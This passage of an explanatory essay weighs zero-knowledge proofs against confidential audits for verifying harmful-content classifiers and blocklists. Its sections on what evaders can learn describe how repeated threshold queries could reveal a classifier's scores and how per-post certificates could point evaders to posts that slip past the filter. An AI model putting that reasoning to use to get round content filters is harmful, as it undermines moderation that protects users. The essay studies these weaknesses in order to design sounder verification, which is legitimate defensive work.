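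The first would make it harder for one government to add material unnoticed, provided the outside groups are independent and examine the entries. The second would let a newspaper ask for proof that a famous protest photograph isn't on the list. How much this reassures anyone depends on the matching rule. In the nine-digit example, the holiday photograph matched although it wasn't listed. If a system accepts near matches, the proof has to show that no listed code is within the limit of the photograph's code. The third lets users discover errors, but only after the match.

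*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) proposes further proofs that show where each entry came from, that every device enforces the same list, and that an auditor can reconstruct all past versions. An auditor could therefore find an entry even if it was removed after a month.

None of these proofs shows that matching is hard to evade. An operator could in principle add a PANDA-style proof for a certified image hash, but PANDA makes the starting input public, and an illegal picture can't be published. The developer would have to commit to the picture too, and the public would depend on the outside groups to confirm that it belongs on the list. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the program.

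### What evaders can still learn

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but that statement may itself reveal a lot. If a developer agreed to prove or refuse any claim of the form "the lowest score in this box is above τ", an outsider could keep changing τ and soon determine that lowest score. If a box could contain a single point, the outsider could learn the score of any input this way. A developer should therefore fix the list of claims in advance.

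Separate proofs for each post would also show evaders which posts have no certificate, with the risks already described for published certificates. Proving only a total, such as "at least 620 of these 900 posts have a certificate", would be safer, using the kind of aggregation that South and colleagues describe for accuracy. The total would not help an evader pick a vulnerable post.

The 900 posts, the permitted changes and the threshold would still have to be public. South and colleagues say that results on a private benchmark are uninformative on their own, although a developer could use a hidden but fixed benchmark to show that a new version beats the old one. For harmful content, publishing the posts has a drawback, because the developer can train on them.

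South and colleagues count a missing proof as a failure because an honest developer can always answer their challenge. But a developer with a robust classifier may be unable to produce a robustness proof, because CROWN is incomplete. Refusing to provide one is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a flaw. A refusal is much more suspicious if competitors with similar classifiers do produce the proof.

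Cryptography can't certify anything that an ordinary verifier can't. Randomised smoothing works on large models, but proving the classifier's votes on 1,000 altered copies of a single post would take 32 days at the speed South and colleagues measured for their language model. The developer would also have to prove that the alterations were random, since it could otherwise keep drawing copies until the vote came out in its favour.

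Most systems also reveal the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), which helps someone who wants to train an imitation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, report that they can hide the architecture with little overhead when proving that a network ran correctly. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, say their protocol can scale to a billion parameters.

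### Or trust an auditor

The plainer alternative is to give an auditor the weights under a confidentiality agreement.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Auditor with confidential access |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to trust for the result | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | The auditor's honesty and skill |
| Who holds the weights | Only the developer | The developer and the auditor |
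| What it can examine | Properties that someone can state exactly and certify | Anything, including attacks on the whole system |
| Who judges the specification | Anyone, since it is public | The auditor, who can keep test posts secret |

Yadav and colleagues object that audits depend on a reference data set and a trusted third party, may leak details of the model, and can't guarantee that every customer gets the same model. The objection about reference data sets also applies to a proof about 900 chosen posts. Yadav and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each customer a certificate for their own application, which suits a bank. A harmful-content classifier that did the same would give evaders a certificate, or an informative refusal, for every post they tried.

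A developer and an auditor can also compute a certificate jointly without the developer seeing the test inputs or the auditor seeing the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that does this in 0.1 to 200 seconds. Hiding the test inputs would stop the developer from training on them. But the security guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol, which a developer under investigation might not do, and outsiders can't check the result.

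A developer can address the most serious objection to audits, that it may switch models afterwards, without a full zero-knowledge certificate. It can publish a commitment to the model's weights and give the weights to an auditor, who checks that they match, runs an ordinary verifier and signs the result together with the commitment. On the larger ReLU network that Zhong and colleagues tested, the ordinary calculation took 0.44 seconds and the proof took 226 seconds. Random challenges can then test whether the audited model is still in service, and the developer needs to produce a slow proof only when challenged. The public still has to trust the auditor's result, but the auditor can also test the filter with attacks that no certificate covers. For a guardrail with billions of parameters, this arrangement is more practical for now than a full zero-knowledge certificate.
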